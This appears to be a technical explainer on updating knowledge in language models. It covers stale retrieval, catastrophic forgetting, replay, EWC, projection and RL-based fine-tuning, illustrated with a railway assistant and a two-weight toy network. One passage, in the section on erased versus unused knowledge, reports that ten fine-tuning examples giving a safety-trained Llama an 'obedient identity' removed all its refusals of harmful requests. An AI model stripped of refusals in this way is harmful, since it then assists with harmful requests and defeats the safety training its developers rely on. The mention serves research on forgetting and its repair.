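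A model can still answer wrongly after retrieving the current version of a fact if it also retrieves an outdated one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. For 74 questions, each model saw the latest statement and three unrelated ones, and both models answered every question correctly. The researchers then swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated version of the fact. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3-14B, and all 50 wrong answers across the two models gave the outdated value.

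The test is harsh because many of the "updates" were false in the real world (one made Thomas Kyd the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the model's trained knowledge often supported the outdated statement. But the railway could easily face the same difficulty, with 60 minutes both in the weights and on a page that somebody forgot to delete.

In another test by Poikarayil and colleagues, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the retrieved text always included the latest statement. The sensible response is to remove outdated entries from the search or mark them clearly as expired, while keeping a copy for passengers whose journeys fall under the old rule.

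That works only if someone knows which entries have expired. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied changes that users imply but don't state. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The assistant should then stop suggesting bike routes, even though the second message doesn't refer to cycling. The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios, placed them in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three questions about each: one asking directly whether the old fact still held, one wrongly assuming that it did, and one requesting help that depended on the change. The best system in the main comparison, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right, though newer models may do better.

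*PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which others, so that when one changes, the system can flag those that depend on it. Before answering a question, the system also checks whether the question rests on an outdated assumption. In the paper's tests, however, the benchmark supplied the dependencies. A real assistant would have to infer them, for example that cycling depends on having two good legs.

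Putting everything into one very long context avoids the search, but models don't use all parts of a long context equally well. *AI amnesia* (Kumari, 2026) describes tests of Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 in which details in the middle of a large context were more likely to go missing or get mixed up with others. One possible cause is training a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle, an explanation Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

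### Whether systems need to learn in their weights

These failures contribute to a larger dispute about whether an AI system must keep changing its weights after release, or whether context and memory are enough. In the same interview, Amodei argued that broad training plus learning from context may be enough for most purposes. He compared learning from context to a person's learning on the job, though a little weaker and shorter-lived, and pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. His main example was programming, where a model can read in one go a codebase that a new employee might need six months to understand.

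Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs is already written down in the code. He gave the example of a video editor who spends months learning his tastes and his audience's. In June, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he added that a model's memory of its context can't grow for ever, and that compressing experience into weights helps a learner to generalise. He also called it wasteful that laboratories use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users without the models learning from it. In a March paper, summarised in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik likewise argue that systems need to keep learning after deployment, as humans and animals do.

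Supporters of keeping new knowledge in the context dispute this. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths are growing 30-fold a year, though it concedes that cost and speed could hold that back. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that AI may not need to learn the way humans do, just as aeroplanes didn't need to flap their wings. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, thinks scaling up present systems will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

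Much of the resistance to learning in the weights is about trust. IBM's Gabe Goodhart says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust today's models partly because their weights don't change, and that a model that kept learning might treat different users differently. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Stephanie Chan warned that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single unchanging model. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* expects a model that learned from a law firm's daily work to outdo any general-purpose one, but notes that a test before release would describe the model only as it was on that day.

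By late 2026 the two sides disagree more about whether such learning is necessary than about whether it is coming. Amodei himself gave it a good chance of being solved within a year or two. Google researchers are working on a compromise. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) set it out in June. As Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains, the model holds new information in short-term components while in use. During a scheduled "sleep", it moves this information into previously unused weights, clears the short-term components and then practises on examples it has generated. When it learned to translate new languages one after another, it lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones. A schedule would at least give testers a fixed point for comparing the model before and after each sleep.

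For updates like the railway's, the case for context is stronger because a refund rule fits in a paragraph that staff can read, correct and delete. Patel's argument is stronger for skills that nobody has managed to write down. The poor scores on *STALE* suggest that context alone also works poorly when a change has many consequences.

The table below turns this into rules of thumb. The refund rule belongs in its second row.

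| How often it changes | How much follows from it | Cost of an error | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily (platform changes) | Little | Low to moderate | Retrieval, deleting each old entry |
| Every year or so (refund rule) | A moderate amount | Moderate | Prompt or retrieval, with the main consequences written out |
| Differs by passenger (usual route) | Little | Low | Lasting memory, with a date on every entry |
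| Rarely (a new fare system) | A great deal | Moderate | Adapter or continued training, with the current rules also in the context |
| Rarely (a station's new name, on a device with no room for a prompt) | Little | Low | Direct edit, keeping the old values |
| At any rate (identity checks) | Any amount | High | Prompt, with ordinary software enforcing the rule |

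## How training on new material damages old knowledge

A whole new fare system, unlike a single refund rule, may be worth training into the weights of the railway's assistant. But if the training material covers only fares, it won't correct the assistant's answers about bicycles and lost property when those start to go wrong.

### An example with two weights

Take a very small network with two inputs, two weights and one output:

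$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The weights start at (1, 0). The old task is to answer 1 when the input is (1, 0), and the network already does this. The new task is to answer 0 when the input is (1, 1). The network answers 1, so its error is 1.

Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For the usual squared error, each move is proportional to the error multiplied by that weight's input. Both inputs are 1 in the new task, so both weights fall by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, they go to (0.9, −0.1), then to (0.82, −0.18), and eventually settle at (0.5, −0.5). The network then gives the correct answer for the new input, but gives 0.5 instead of 1 for the old one.

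The weights (1, −1) would solve both tasks. Training on the new task alone doesn't find them because any two weights that add up to zero solve that task, and gradient descent stops at the nearest such pair. If the training alternated between the old and new examples, it would reach (1, −1).

How much damage a step does depends on how far the two inputs overlap. One step on the new task changes the old answer by

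$$\Delta y_{\text{old}} = -\eta \, e_{\text{new}} \, (x_{\text{old}} \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

where η is the step size, *e* is the error on the new task, and the dot product multiplies matching inputs and adds up the results. Here it is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, so the first step lowers the old answer by 0.1. If the new input had been (0, 1), the dot product would have been zero and the old answer would have survived.

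A network can also lack the capacity to learn every task. Suppose it must also answer 1 when the input is (0, 1). The second weight would then have to be both −1 and 1, so no training method could make the network get all three tasks right.

### From sums to language models

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involved adding one, and then on 17 that involved adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training. It was 1% after five more rounds and zero by the fifteenth. People who learned lists of word pairs in a comparable experiment forgot the old pairs gradually. French attributes the network's forgetting to shared weights, which also let it generalise to cases it has not seen.

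Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the experiment and then retrained the network on the sums it had forgotten. Its score on them rose from 12.5% to 97.5% in five rounds, which they took as a sign that some of the knowledge had survived. But the network did about as well over those five rounds on sums with three, which it had never seen, and this weakens the evidence. It did better on the old sums only over 25 rounds.

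They also phased in new sums while continuing to train the network on old ones. It still got 91% of the first set right 35 rounds after it had last seen them. They argued that this is closer to how children learn arithmetic.

Unlike these early networks, language models have already had a lot of training when they start learning new material. French describes work from the 1990s in which first training a network on a random sample of a subject with regular patterns eliminated catastrophic forgetting in later learning. Language models still forget, but usually only part of what they know.

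Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, investigated when this forgetting is unavoidable. They trained small models of 6 million weights on English and Spanish text, some on 20 tokens per weight and others on 17,000. They then trained them further on Spanish while penalising changes to their earlier predictions. The lightly trained models improved their Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained models, much like the two-weight network with three tasks, had little capacity left and could improve their Spanish only by getting worse at English.

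Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones that started with equal skill. This seems to conflict with a study cited by Hou and colleagues, in which larger models forgot more, across sizes from 1 to 7 billion weights. Larger models usually start with more skill and so have more to lose, which may explain the difference.

Marek and colleagues found that smaller training steps caused less forgetting, but halving the step size roughly doubled the number of steps needed, and below a certain size there was no further benefit. In a test with a model of 205 million weights, training with LoRA, an adapter method, led the model to learn less of the new material and forget more of the old than ordinary fine-tuning did.

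### Which facts break

If an update damages only some old facts, the railway's staff would like to know which ones before they run it. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a map of facts called FACTPROP. The map links 100,015 entities, such as people, places and companies, through 432,562 facts of 39 kinds. One fact links the game Minecraft to its developer, Mojang Studios. The researchers used a language model to generate candidate facts and kept those they could confirm in the public database Wikidata. They left out questions with several right answers, such as the name of someone's child, so that a changed answer would be wrong.

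They tested Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B (the last number in each name is the number of weights in billions). In each update they replaced one true fact with a plausible false one, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They trained a LoRA adapter on 650 questions and answers, 150 of which taught the false fact. To limit the damage, 400 others covered true facts from distant parts of the map and 100 covered other subjects. They then tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links away. They counted only facts that the model had got right before the update, and asked about each in exactly the same words as before.

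Of about 139,000 such answers, 36% changed from right to wrong. The rate ranged from 21% for Gemma to 52% for Qwen3.5-9B, with no clear relation to model size.

The damage faded only a little with distance. In one experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, 93.9% of answers flipped at one link from the update and 74.6% at five. Zhang and colleagues describe this as errors spreading along the links. But an entity on their map has nearly nine links on average, so five steps can reach almost any other entity, and this small decline could equally reflect general damage to the model. The marking may also have added some flips, because it would not have counted a correct answer inside a longer sentence as a match.

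The number of facts that shared an answer did help to predict the flips. Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular if many other facts on the map have the same answer. The most popular answer is "United States". In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones, even when the update concerned a rare fact. This is surprising because rare facts are generally harder for models to learn, but the study included only facts that the models already knew.

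Zhang and colleagues also report that *updating* a popular fact damages other knowledge more than updating a rare one. The evidence for this is much weaker. The pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B, and another of their experiments on the same model suggests the opposite. In that experiment, updating ten rare facts without any protection flipped 85.1% of the tested answers on average, while updating ten popular ones flipped 80.5%.

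Name similarity explained very little of the flipping. When the updated and tested entities had nearly identical names, as with Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, 63.5% of answers flipped. But fewer than 1% of pairs were this similar, and flip rates for pairs with low and moderate similarity were almost the same (35.1% and 35.6%). Among facts at the same distance from the same update, the average correlation between name similarity and flipping was almost zero.

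Zhang and colleagues used popularity to design a remedy, *PopAnchor*. During the update, it also penalises the model for changing its answers to a small set of questions with popular answers, called anchors:

$$L = L_{\text{update}} + 0.1 \sum_{x \in A} KL\big(P_{\text{old}}(\cdot|x) \,\|\, P_{\text{new}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term rewards learning the new fact. The second adds up the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers to the anchor questions *A*. Zhang and colleagues compared popular anchors with random ones and with anchors that had rare answers. They used their own map and two public collections of false facts, CounterFact and MQuAKE-CF, from which they taught 100 false facts at a time. The figures are the share of previously correct answers that flipped:

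| Anchors | FACTPROP, Qwen3.5-9B | CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | CounterFact, Gemma | MQuAKE-CF, Qwen3.5-9B | MQuAKE-CF, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 89.9% | 76.5% | 89.7% | 9.3% |
| Random | 74.7% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 48.3% | 35.1% |
| Rare | 71.6% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 69.8% | 17.5% |
| Popular | 68.0% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 41.4% | 6.2% |

Popular anchors gave the best results every time, and as few as five of them helped on FACTPROP. But more than half of the answers still flipped in three of the five tests, so PopAnchor alone is not enough to justify releasing a model. Random anchors did more harm than no anchors in the last column.

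Before any training, the railway's staff can use this to rank cases by how likely their answers are to flip. Suppose 60 of the 800 cases whose answers should stay the same have the answer "the main ticket office", while most of the others have unique answers. The staff should forecast more flips among the 60 and test them first. They should also choose some of their anchors from questions similar to those 60, but not from the test cases.

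The staff can't tell from the ranking how many answers will flip. Without anchors, the rate in the table ranges from 9% to 90% depending on the model and the facts, so they would need to try the update on a copy of their own model. They might also see less damage than Zhang and colleagues did. Those updates taught falsehoods that conflicted with much of what the models had learned, whereas a true fact about a new fare should conflict with less. A few of the nearby flips may even have been reasonable consequences of the false fact.

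### False answers after training on unfamiliar facts

Research on *hallucination* has also found this problem. The word usually means a model stating something false as if it were true, but the studies here use it only for a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before the training. Hallucination in this sense is a form of knowledge loss, though a user who gets a confident wrong answer won't know that the model has lost anything.

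Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on different mixtures of facts that it already knew and facts that it didn't. It learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and *U* is the same for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown and the model fits everything, the formula gives 36.4%. If training stops when the model has fitted all the known facts but only a fifth of the unknown ones, it gives 39.7%. Gekhman and colleagues therefore suggested stopping training early or removing the unknown facts, but neither helps a railway that is training its assistant in order to teach it facts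 it doesn't know.

Later work points more towards interference than towards an earlier, popular explanation that such training teaches a model the habit of answering without knowing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), from Huawei's translation centre, found that the overall share of new facts mattered less than whether one *type* of knowledge was entirely new. Afterwards, models paid less attention to the key names in a question and relied too much on the words around them. Adding a few known facts late in the training largely repaired this. So if every training example about fares describes a new fare, the railway should add examples of fares that haven't changed.

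In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations against each other. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the new facts caused the damage rather than fine-tuning itself.

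They then taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after a million facts with realistic names, but by no more than 4 after a million facts with codes. Both kinds of place were equally new to the model, so a habit of guessing should have developed in both cases. The result also suggests that the model had not run out of room, because it learned a million facts with codes and lost little accuracy on real places.

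What differed was the overlap with real places inside the network. Kaplan and colleagues measured this before training by comparing the internal activity that each name produced, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They also tried two kinds of partly scrambled name:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
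| Mostly scrambled | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Slightly scrambled | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is compatible with the weak role of spelling in FACTPROP. "Bergadena" and "Milan" share few letters, but they are similar in the way that matters here, because the network treats both as cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the dot product from the two-weight example. For an old fact *h*, they square its overlap ρ with each of the *M* new facts and add up the results:

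$$S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_{jh}^2 \qquad\qquad \Pr(\text{forget } h) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

Here *m* is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival before training, η is the step size, *d* is the number of dimensions in the network's internal representation, and *g* is a function that falls as its input rises. So a fact is more at risk when its lead is small or the steps are large. If 10,000 new facts each overlap with the old one by 0.1, *S* is 100. If each overlaps by 0.3, *S* is 900 and the disturbance, which is proportional to the square root of *S*, is three times as large. The formula is good for ranking facts by risk but not for predicting how many the model will forget.

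If the railway has access to its current model's internal activity, it could measure these overlaps before training. It might find that adding a new ticket called the Flexi Saver puts at risk what the assistant knows about the old Saver Flex. Popularity is a separate warning sign, because it concerns a fact's answer, while overlap concerns its subject. Neither research group measured both on the same facts, so it would help for the staff to check both.

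### Erased knowledge and unused knowledge

When the updated assistant gets an old question wrong, it may still have the knowledge but no longer use it, as happened with some of the models that Kim and colleagues retrained. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe a model that kept nearly all of its old knowledge but stopped using it. They trained the model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them, then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

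To find out how much the model still knew about the original people, the researchers briefly retrained it on questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. The people were invented independently, so the model could not work out birthdays in the second half from facts about the first. Accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100% when this retraining came after the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% when it came at the end. The model had mostly kept the facts but lost the ability to use them to answer the questions.

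Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out one way this can happen. They trained a small language model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, that had no answers in common. For example, the two groups came from different sets of towns. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's set. The model's recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. As it learned them, its recall of A partly recovered, although A never reappeared in the training. Its recall of A then went into a slow, lasting decline.

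The cause again lies in what the facts share. All questions about home towns look much alike to the network, so their internal representations have a large part in common. Early in the training, every new fact pushes this common part towards B's towns. If α is the strength of the common part and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts, every old representation *h* moves at roughly the same rate:

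$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

The model therefore starts to favour B's towns for everyone. But the representations all move together, so the differences between them remain, and these differences hold the information about who came from where. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed size, so a large common part shrinks the details of individual facts, including the new ones. Once the model has learned those details, training reduces the common part again and the old answers return. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts build up and cause the lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common movement, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

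The researchers found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a model pre-trained on ordinary text. Its old facts recovered when the new ones paired invented people with random employers and cities, but not when the new ones paired real products with their makers. A car's name hints that its maker is a car company, so the common movement remained useful and training never reversed it. A fare system has many such regularities, so the railway shouldn't count on its old answers coming back by themselves.

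In both cases, Palit and colleagues restored most of the old facts by removing one direction from the change to each grid of weights. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The repair also erased some of the model's new facts, and they tried it on only one pre-trained model.

The timing of tests therefore matters. Gekhman and colleagues advised stopping training early, which made sense for training sets that mixed known and unknown facts. When the training set contains only new facts, as in Palit and colleagues' experiments, stopping early could leave the old facts at their least accessible. The staff should test several versions of the model saved during training, not just the last.

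They can also borrow Zheng and colleagues' test. Suppose 200 of the 720 answers that should not have changed are wrong after the fares training. The staff make a copy of the assistant, retrain it briefly on the right answers to 100 of those 200 questions and test it on the other 100. If it gets 90 of them right, most of the knowledge was still there. The test works only if the first 100 answers don't reveal the rest, so two versions of the same question must go in the same half.

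When a model still has knowledge but has stopped using it, a short round of training on old questions may be enough to restore it, and the questions needn't cover every fact that seems to be missing. Zheng and colleagues found that training a safety-trained Llama model on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and that training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. Retraining on old questions could also undo the update, so the staff would have to check the new fares again afterwards.

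Practice on other questions can't bring back a fact that has been erased. The railway has to supply that fact again, either by training the model on it or by putting it in a document the assistant can consult. If the model is nearly full, like the heavily trained one in Marek and colleagues' experiment, training the fact back in may push out something else, so the document is safer.

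## Training methods that protect old knowledge

After training on its new task alone, the two-weight network settled at (0.5, −0.5) and gave 0.5 where it used to give 1, although the weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks. Methods that protect old knowledge are designed to steer training towards solutions like (1, −1). Several of them work perfectly on a network this small. On a language model, they need resources the railway may not have, such as the model's original training data. Recent research has focused more on who writes the answers that a model trains on.

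### Three ways to reach (1, −1)

*Replay* mixes old examples into the new training. Suppose the two-weight network alternates between its old example and its new one, with a step size of 0.1. The first weight falls from 1 to about 0.7 over the first eight rounds and then climbs back to 1, while the second weight falls steadily to −1. A developer who stopped after eight rounds would therefore stop when the network's answer to the old example was least accurate. Replay needs old examples, and each one adds training time.

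*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the old examples with a penalty for moving weights that the old task depends on. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) gives the formula:

$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2 \qquad\qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x;\theta^{\text{old}})}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

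Here θᵢ is a weight and λ sets how much the old task matters. *F*ᵢ, the weight's *Fisher information*, measures how strongly the old model's answers respond to a small change in that weight. The average runs over old inputs *x* and over answers *y* drawn from the old model.

If we treat the two-weight network's output as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the Fisher information of each weight is the average square of its input. The old input was (1, 0), so *F* is (1, 0), and the penalty holds the first weight near 1 but leaves the second free. At (1, −1) both the penalty and the new error are zero, so training ends there for any positive λ. If the penalty instead held both weights equally, with λ at 1 and the loss at half the squared error, training would stop at (0.67, −0.33), where both answers are off by 0.33.

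Many programs use a shortcut called the *empirical Fisher*, which is calculated from the recorded right answers instead of answers drawn from the model. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) points out that examples the model already fits well then contribute very little, although later training can still make the model forget them. The two-weight network is an extreme case because its old error is exactly zero. The empirical Fisher is therefore (0, 0), the penalty disappears, and training ends at (0.5, −0.5), as it would without protection.

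*Projection* removes from each training step *g* the part that would change the answer to an old input *x*:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot x}{x \cdot x}\,x$$

The first step on the new task would be (−0.1, −0.1). Projection removes the part along (1, 0) and leaves (0, −0.1), so the weights move to (1, −0.1), then (1, −0.19), and eventually (1, −1). The old answer doesn't change. But each independent old input uses up one direction, and a network with two weights has only two directions. Once it has both tasks to protect, projection prevents it from learning a third.

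### Moving up to a language model

Firms that adapt someone else's model rarely have its training data. Marek and colleagues found that a language model can generate a substitute. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text much like its pre-training data, including a medical abstract, a history of Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips, and penalised any change in its predictions on the generated text, similar to how PopAnchor uses its anchor questions. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

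The penalty worked equally well on text borrowed from another model's training set. Training on the borrowed text without the penalty caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because the borrowed text was itself new to the model.

Text that a model writes unprompted may contain nothing about bicycles or lost property. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested whether replay protects subjects it doesn't cover. Before training Qwen3-4B on a new classification task, they had the old version write questions and answers in the style of four familiar benchmarks. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 points when the replay covered only one of the familiar benchmarks. It rose by 1.1 points when the replay covered all four familiar benchmarks. Accuracy on the new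 task rose by about 28 points each time. This is a reason for the railway to include a little text on every subject in its replay, instead of a lot on one.

When training time is limited, replay leaves less of it for new material. In another of their experiments, replayed questions replaced 59 of 256 new medical questions. This reduced the worst loss on an old benchmark from 1.56 points to 0.68, but it also reduced the gain on medical questions from 1.17 points to 0.49. Average scores also understated the damage. In one run without replay, accuracy on old benchmarks rose by 0.05 points even though 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong, because 3.61% went from wrong to right.

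If a firm does have old examples, it needn't keep many. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on sequences of tasks, using adapters throughout. The replay methods kept 2% of each old task's data. The figures are average scores over all the tasks in a sequence at the end of training:

| Method | 5 classification tasks | 15 mixed tasks | 15 text-writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
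| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| EWC | 51.0 | 44.8 | 32.9 |
| Orthogonal adapters (O-LoRA) | 59.4 | 54.1 | 23.7 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 65.1 | 64.5 | 34.7 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| All tasks trained together | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

FOREVER schedules replay by how far the weights have moved. It defines a "day" as the amount of movement over the first 24 steps and replays old examples after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 such days, a pattern borrowed from research on human memory. It also penalises weight changes during replay, so the improvement may not be due to the schedule alone.

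EWC does worse in this table than in the two-weight example, and one likely reason is that it keeps only one Fisher number per weight. The full Fisher matrix also records how weights act together, but for 8 billion weights it would have 64 billion billion entries. Suppose the old input in the two-weight example had been (1, 1). Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount wouldn't change the answer, but EWC would penalise both changes. Inputs inside a language model look like (1, 1) more often than (1, 0).

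Even the short version stores two numbers for every weight, its old value and its Fisher information, and needs some old data to calculate the Fisher information. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) used exam questions as a stand-in for the old data. This protects only what the questions test, so the railway would want to add its own. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids the extra calculation by reusing squared gradients that the training program already keeps. This worked slightly better than the usual Fisher numbers on image tasks. However, someone who downloads a finished model usually gets only the weights, not the squared gradients.

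Projection runs out of unused directions, as it does with two weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 independent directions, and a varied collection of text will use all of them to some extent. Developers can therefore protect only the directions that matter most. O-LoRA protects less, since it keeps each new adapter out of the directions used by earlier adapters but does nothing specific to protect the knowledge in the original weights.

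An ordinary adapter doesn't prevent interference. If an adapter could change both weights of the small network, it would end at (0.5, −0.5), like plain training. If it could change only the second weight, it would reach (1, −1). If it could change only the first, it would reach (0, 0) and lose the old answer completely. A LoRA adapter restricts training, but the restriction isn't chosen to protect old knowledge, which may be why studies disagree about it. Marek and colleagues saw it learn less and forget more. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) found that it often forgot less but also learned less.

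### RL's Razor

Another way to protect old knowledge is to change the answers the model trains on. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce answers written by a person or another model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning is usually *on-policy*, which means the model trains on answers it produces as it learns.

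In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning make a model forget. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot controller with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They measured forgetting with six general benchmarks for the language model and with opening and closing drawers for the robot. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the methods at equal skill on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost untouched, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills. The loss was steepest when the new task was maths.

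To find out why, they looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the *new* task:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx f\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new}}\big[KL\big(P_{\text{old}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,P_{\text{new}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]\Big)$$

where *f* is a fitted quadratic curve. This would be very convenient, because a developer could predict damage to old skills without having any old data.

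Much of the evidence comes from a toy setting. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothes. They then trained it further to tell even digits from odd, where any even digit counted as a right answer for a picture of an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this setting and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58% in the toy setting, even when weighted by Fisher information as in EWC.

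In the toy setting, they could also test whether staying close to the old model reduces forgetting without reinforcement learning. Of all the ways to label the digits that got even or odd right every time, they calculated the one closest to the old model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers written by a model already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from which answers the model learns, and any method that supplies answers close to the old model's should share it.

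On-policy training finds nearby answers because it can only reward what the model already tends to say. Suppose the network looks at an even digit and answers "4" half the time, "6" a tenth of the time and "7" the rest. Training rewards "4" and "6" and moves the probability of "7" to them in proportion, giving about 83% and 17%. The divergence of the new answers from the old is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, and no other way of always giving an even digit has a smaller one. Someone writing labels by hand might mark every even picture "6". That is equally correct, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. (These figures put the new model first. The law puts the old model first, which predicted slightly better in the toy setting.)

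There are also many correct ways to tell a passenger that a 40-minute delay qualifies for a refund. A supervised example teaches both the rule and one particular wording. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a very simple classifier, that fitting the style of correct examples can be enough to disturb answers learned earlier.

### Disputes over the law

The two-weight network shows that the law can't hold everywhere. Any weights that solve the new task output 0 for the new input, so the divergence on the new task is the same at (0.5, −0.5) as at (1, −1). But the old answer is halved at (0.5, −0.5) and unchanged at (1, −1).

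Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make a similar objection about real models. Divergence on the new task can stand in for forgetting, they argue, only when the new task's questions are close enough to the old ones. They prove a limit that uses the old questions instead:

$$|\text{change in old score}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\text{old}}}$$

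*B* is the range of possible scores, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and *D̄* is the average divergence per token on the old task. For answers of up to 100 tokens scored from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.0001 guarantees that the score falls by no more than 0.07. At 0.01 the guaranteed limit is 0.71, which is nearly useless, though the real loss may be far smaller. For small changes, EWC's penalty approximates this divergence. Marek and colleagues penalised the same divergence on generated text. The railway can measure the divergence directly because it has its own old questions.

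Luo and colleagues also trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks, one after another, including navigation and reading financial charts. With standard reinforcement learning, the models forgot earlier tasks. Penalising divergence on the current task's questions, as many reinforcement learning programs do, slowed new learning and did not prevent the forgetting. The researchers think earlier studies reported better results partly because those studies used older benchmarks, which the models had probably seen in pre-training.

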